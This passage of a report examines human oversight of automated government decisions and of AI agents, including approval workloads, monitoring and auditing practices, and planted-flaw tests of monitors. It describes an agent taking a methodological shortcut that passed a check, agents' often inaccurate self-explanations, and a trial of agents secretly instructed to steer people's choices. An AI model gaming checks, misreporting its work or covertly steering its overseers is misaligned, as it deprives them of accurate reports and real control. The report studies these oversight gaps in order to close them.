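Each role needs different working conditions. A person who is there to add friction needs no expertise, and it may be enough that their signature takes time. A corrector needs the file, the time to read it and permission to disagree. States that require a doctor to review denials presumably want correction and perhaps reasons, but the doctors at Cigna seem to have been stand-ins. Vasquez's official role was resilience, and in practice she also filled the accountability role. Combining the two is reasonable only if the person has the means to prevent the failure they will answer for.

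The three authors disagree about how good machines are, and they take no position on which decisions to delegate. They want regulators to state the person's role and then regulate the whole system, including its screens, training and staffing, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors. Such regulation would have been useful in Tempe, where it mattered how many people were in the car and which brakes were switched on.

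EDPS approaches the problem from the other side and lists twelve assumptions about oversight that often prove false, each with a real case. Some concern the software, such as the belief that it will hand over control when it meets an unusual situation. Most concern the people and their employers:

| False assumption | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Durham police's tool for predicting reoffending, from 2017 | Officers had the final say on custody but frequently followed the score |
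| The overseers have authority | British exam grades, 2020 | About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted; the external advisory group could not change the algorithm's use |
| The overseers can override the system in practice | Polish job centres, 2014–2019 | Some managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above |
| People will make up for weak software | IBM's Watson for Oncology | It recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it |
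| The overseers know what to do | A Basque tool for predicting domestic violence | Judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores |

According to the Polish entry, the clerk who put a single mother in the third profile had the formal power to change the category, but an override could cause trouble for her manager.

Some cases fit the assumptions better than others. The exam advisers were outside experts who did not oversee individual grades, so their lack of power is weak evidence about a caseworker's. Officers in Durham may have followed the score because they agreed with it. Judges in Dane County mostly made the decision the tool recommended even when they had not seen its advice. EDPS uses Robodebt to illustrate the false assumption that overseers will have fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues list as their fourth condition. But Centrelink's staff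 may not have wished anyone harm. Careful review made it harder to meet their targets, and managers could have changed those targets without replacing any staff.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that expertise develops through contact with colleagues, developers and the people whose cases one decides, so oversight depends on those relationships as well as on the person using the system. A caseworker who sees a high-confidence score may stop consulting colleagues. A chatbot is a poor substitute for them, because leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did in a study that Banks cites. Banks does not measure whether more contact improves decisions.

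Relationships protect claimants only if they lead to someone who will act, as Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates. Recipients told Centrelink that their debts were wrong, and in 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned senior managers about false debts. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. Taylor understood the problem, meant well and was in contact with others who understood it, but none of those who listened to her and could have stopped the scheme chose to.

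### Keeping the check or removing it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial software, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. For example, after Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a facial recognition match, officials blamed the officers' poor work.

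Poor human review may still be better than none. Few figures exist on this, but Michigan's unemployment agency provides some. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for suspected benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The state eventually reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million.

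Of every 1,000 accusations in Michigan, 930 fell on innocent people when no one reviewed the case, and 440 when someone did. The agency did not assign cases to reviewers at random, so the reviewed cases may have been stronger from the start. Still, a difference that large is hard to dismiss. Removing Michigan's reviewers because Robodebt seemed to show that reviewers are useless would have made things much worse, even though they let through many false accusations.

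In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) draws the opposite conclusion about decision aids, arguing that decision-makers should commit in advance to defer to the AI if they know that they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, because people who do so follow the AI's advice least when it would help them most. The argument has some force for the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, most of whom did worse than the algorithm. With MIDAS, however, such a commitment would have bound the state to a program that was nearly always wrong. An office has to find out how accurate a system is before committing to defer to it.

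Case reports can't settle which situation is more common. Investigators and journalists look into systems that have failed badly, rather than cases where a clerk corrected a refusal. A crash report describes the night a safety driver failed to brake, but doesn't record how often other drivers braked in time. We therefore can't calculate from these cases how often human review works or how many people it protects.

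These cases are much more useful for explaining how human oversight fails. The NTSB had the car's data and a video of Vasquez's face. The Australian royal commission could compel ministers and officials to give evidence, and it obtained legal advice from 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. No experiment would have uncovered that advice, or the fear of scrutiny that kept Polish managers from allowing overrides.

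Green's answer to the objection is that an agency can also decide not to use the software, rather than only choosing whether to use it with a reviewer. He proposes two stages before an agency may use it. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight will work. Then the public must be able to review the justification, and a democratic body must approve it.

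Centrelink could have found out in a few weeks whether it met the first requirement. Staff had collected payslips in old cases, so it could have taken, say, 500 of those cases and compared each person's real fortnightly income with the average. It could also have given officials notices with known errors and counted how many they caught while working to their usual targets. A public review might then have revealed the legal advice before Centrelink sent the first notice. These tests and reviews cost money and delay systems that work, which matters when the existing process is also harming people.

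The second stage would probably have done less for Dutch parents. In 2013, after news reports about a gang that had exploited the benefits system, politicians across parliament demanded stricter action against fraud, and they might well have approved the risk model. Testing it on old files could have shown that foreign nationality raised the risk score. Neither stage would have changed the rule that cost families most, the demand that they repay everything, because it came from how officials and judges read the law, not from an algorithm.

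## Records of AI agents at work

Robodebt's software made one simple comparison for each person it flagged, so Centrelink's officials could in principle have checked every debt. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task, and it chooses most of them as it goes. Anyone who wants to control its decisions must first work out which actions to look at.

### More actions than anyone can approve

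Suppose an agent takes an action every ten seconds, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message, and a person needs 30 seconds to understand and approve each one. The agent's 360 actions in an hour would then take three hours to approve. If the agent waits for every approval, it works at a quarter of its normal speed, and its supervisor spends three quarters of the day approving actions.

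Many people supervise several agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Six agents at the pace above take 2,160 actions an hour, which would take 18 hours to approve. A supervisor who tried to approve them all in one hour would have 1.7 seconds for each, compared with the 12 seconds per traveller that the border guards had in Wagner's example.

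Reading only what the agents produce is also a lot of work. Even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees now spend time building tools that show them what the agents are doing. When OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, they generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them full-time. Nobody had to, because a computer could verify the finished proof, but no program can similarly verify that a claimant deserved to lose her benefit.

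Pistillo and colleagues also quote a finding by Wilmers and colleagues that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. If people always answered at once, the sessions would take a fifth of the time. The 80% figure overstates how much human approval slows work, since someone with six sessions open loses little time when one waits. But it explains why companies look for ways to ask people less often.

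### How people supervise coding agents

The best public data on how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default it asks before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions for a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times allowed this in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions allowed it in over 40%.

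Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that as people gain experience, they keep overseeing the agent but switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase comes from how the product works, because users who have to approve every action can refuse one and have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

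In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3 out of 100 turns. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't measure how many turns needed correcting.

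Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of its stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. This resembles the off-switch game, in which a machine benefits from asking when it is unsure what a person wants. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

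Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, humans were less involved in more complex tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

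The kind of decisions people make matters as well as the number. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Licklider had proposed much the same division, although he also expected people to judge the results.

By the middle of 2026, some programmers had replaced step-by-step instructions to their agents with *loops*, which specify in advance what starts the agent, what it should achieve, how to check the result and when to stop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classified 50 loops from a public collection by their main check. This was an automatic test or rule in 35 loops, another AI model's opinion in 11, and a person's approval in only one. Published examples don't show how most people work,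 but these suggest that programmers take people out of the process mainly where a test can check whether the work succeeded. Macedo warns against treating a model's opinion as such a test.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

A correct result can come from a bad method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks. They argue that people delegate discretion as well as work when they use an agent, because the agent decides which procedure to follow.

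In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

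Suppose a shortcut for averaging the speeds of three flies is to use the second fly's speed. If the flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres a second, the shortcut gives the right answer, 10. If the next three move at 4, 6 and 14, it gives 6, but the average is 8. An agent that prepares benefit claims could make the same kind of mistake by treating one month's bank balance as typical of the whole year. An auditor who checked only whether the agent's totals looked reasonable might miss this for a long time.

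Passi and Singh call this kind of check *post-hoc auditing*, which means reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished. The audit can take longer than the task was worth. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking the agent to explain itself would be quicker, but Passi and Singh consider this a poor substitute for records because agents' explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

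*Real-time monitoring* means watching an agent while there is still time to intervene. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, showed how a person might do this by glancing at a graph instead of reading hundreds of lines of records. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if a graph of their positions doesn't show two opposite waves, something has already gone wrong.

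But the graph can look right when the analysis is wrong. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The waves on the graph still alternate, and the program reports no errors. A quick check catches only the faults its designer had in mind. The evidence on monitoring is also rather thin, because the laboratory usually examined its agents' work after they had finished. Ryo's graph therefore illustrates how monitoring could work more than how well it does.

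*Steering* happens before the agent starts, when a user can restrict its access to files, set a budget, require approval for certain actions, or explain the task in more detail. The biologists disagreed about how much to explain. Short instructions left more of the method to the agent, which exposed its assumptions. When the scientists wrote long instructions, they had already done much of the thinking, so the agent's success was weaker evidence of its ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but the long ones cost more to run.

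Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and can control it. These conditions resemble those of Sterz and colleagues, but Passi and Singh put more of the responsibility on the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. They want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They want organisations to decide in advance who may halt an agent or withdraw its access, and to give those people time for the job. One laboratory's experience can't show how common these failures are, but its scientists nearly accepted an answer produced by the wrong method, even though they knew their field and were looking for mistakes.

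### Agents that do AI research

AI companies have delegated more to agents than almost any other employer, and they publish some figures about it. Pistillo and colleagues divide their research work into three parts and compare how far each has passed to agents:

| Part of the work | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Write most of the code, including over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026 | Direct some tasks closely and supervise others |
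| Review | Monitor other agents and filter what the monitors flag | Review less than 0.01% of agent activity for safety |
| Decision-making | Propose experiments, and in some projects design them | Set the higher-level direction and make go/no-go decisions |

Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model or start an expensive training run.

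The best-known figure, the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that agents "led" in August 2026, concerns execution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains how the company calculated it. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated, finding no category in which AI worked entirely alone.

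An AI therefore judged how much AI was doing, which may have introduced errors in either direction. The average also doesn't show how agents' work is spread across projects. It would be much the same if agents led about a quarter of the tasks in every project or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, agents would already be leading whole lines of research with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such projects separately.

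The review figure covers only dedicated safety review, not what employees read of their own agents' work. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' task records went to a person for safety review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million records a week on its most-used internal platform, so a person reviews at most about one in a million.

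According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Checking each one for ten seconds would have kept about 17,000 people busy full time for the month, so people could not have reviewed them all. But the number of decisions doesn't explain why people review only 50 of the flagged records. At five minutes each, about ten people could review 5,000 a week, and a little over 200 could review all the flagged records. The company has chosen how much to spend on human review, and it could reasonably spend more.

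Another monitor checks actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000 in August. Like a low override rate, a low block rate doesn't show how well the monitor works.

Decision-making has changed least, but people's part in it may already be smaller than it appears. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left to a person was setting the direction. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which agents were secretly instructed to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. As with the bail judges in Dane County, the agents' influence can't be measured without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, a chief scientist who approves a release after reading an agent's summary of tests that other agents ran has formal authority over the release but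 may have much less real authority.

### Lists and planted flaws

Pistillo and colleagues want governments to set a disclosure standard under which AI companies would list the decisions they reserve for people and report any case in which an agent made one. The list might cover large training runs, releases, weakening the monitoring of agents, and shutting agents down. Anthropic has said it is considering a requirement for people to review and approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones. Outsiders could hold a company to a published list, though it couldn't show whether people had thought about the decisions they approved.

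To test how well monitors and human reviewers catch problems in AI agents' routine work, testers would insert faults, such as a malicious change to a program, and count how many get past both. American clinical laboratories already face a similar requirement. They must test samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, or face sanctions.

The number of flaws a company appears to miss depends on what it counts as catching one. Suppose a company's testers plant 100 flaws. The monitor flags 90, automated filters pass 30 of those to a human reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 24. The monitor's success rate is 90% and the reviewer's is 80%, but the reviewer has recognised only 24% of all the flaws. Pistillo and colleagues define a miss as a flaw that neither monitor nor person identifies. By that definition the company missed 10, although 76 may have remained in place unless the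 monitor blocked them itself. A better standard would count how many flaws a person or system stopped.

Companies have begun to test their monitors this way, and Apollo Research has run some of the tests, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review step, and OpenAI has left reliability standards for its reviewers to future work.

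Planting flawed proposals to test the people who approve reserved decisions is a good idea but hard to carry out. A company makes few such decisions, so the results would be imprecise. If approvers rejected 8 of 10 flawed proposals, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A fake proposal for a huge training run would also be hard to disguise, because a real one would involve many people. It would be easier to plant an error in the evidence for a real proposal and reveal it before the decision took effect.

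Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to respond. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. At one action every ten seconds, an agent could take 900 actions in that time. A sudden rise in flags would lengthen these delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

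Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to disclose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would help if the evaluators could also publish what they find. Pistillo and colleagues note that the published version of the most extensive independent assessment so far left out most of the decisive evidence.

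### What developers ask of users and models

Developers also set conditions for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and migration. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions in fields such as law, medicine and finance before they reached a consumer.

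These conditions apply to many of the decisions this report covers, including private lenders' decisions, which Engin and colleagues' non-delegable core may leave out. But a rule that only requires human review would allow a ten-second check. The developer also has few ways to enforce such a rule. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that seems to act alone may have a human reviewer on the customer's side whom the company can't see. Presumably, a customer could also claim to have a reviewer who doesn't exist.

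Such terms also place the duty on the customer. When OpenAI introduced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can stop it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over.

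In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its description of how its models should behave around five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are normally the clearest sign of what someone wants. OpenAI said it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

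The person giving the instructions is often not the person the decision affects. A benefit officer might tell a model to complete all refusals by itself. Following that instruction would respect the officer's intent but do nothing for the agency of the woman who was holding her brother's deposit. A general value leaves the model to weigh the officer's intent against the woman's agency, so an office that wants a person to decide refusals should require that in its own rules and in the agent's permissions.

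### Setting limits in advance

Limits set in advance can cover which files an agent may open, how much it may spend and which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It says laws should focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so would benefit from such a rule, but the number of approvals this would take supports its argument against requiring one for every action.

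By the same arithmetic, requiring human approval only for irreversible actions looks feasible. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% were classified as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share applied to the six agents with 2,160 actions an hour, a person would have to approve about 17 an hour. Allowing two minutes to consider each one, this would take about 35 minutes.

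However, an action that is easy to reverse can still have very serious consequences. If an agent changes a claim's status to "refused", the office can change it back in seconds, but the claimant may lose her home before it does. Limits therefore have to cover effects on people as well as on the computer system. They also depend on correctly identifying which actions are irreversible. If software does this and misses one in ten, nearly two irreversible actions an hour will go ahead without anyone's approval.

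Harmless actions can also add up to a decision. Suppose the office lets an agent prepare claims but leaves refusals to an officer. The agent opens the woman's file, reads her bank statement and writes a summary that leaves out her brother's letter. The agent has stayed within every limit, but an officer who reads only the summary will probably refuse the claim. Approving each step would not have helped much, because opening a file and writing a summary both look reasonable.

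Limits can also weaken over time. Anyone who gains from faster work has a reason to add exceptions, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that users can change which actions their agents' safeguards block. Someone whose targets don't depend on the agent's speed should therefore set the limits, and the office should record every exception. Even then, exceptions that are each sensible might together leave people with little to decide, as in gradual disempowerment.

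Limits work best when they free up time for the decisions people still make. In one hour, an officer could approve 2,160 actions at about 1.7 seconds each, or she could spend 20 minutes on each of three proposed refusals with the original documents in front of her. If one of those refusals were the woman's, the officer would have time to read the letter and ring the bank.
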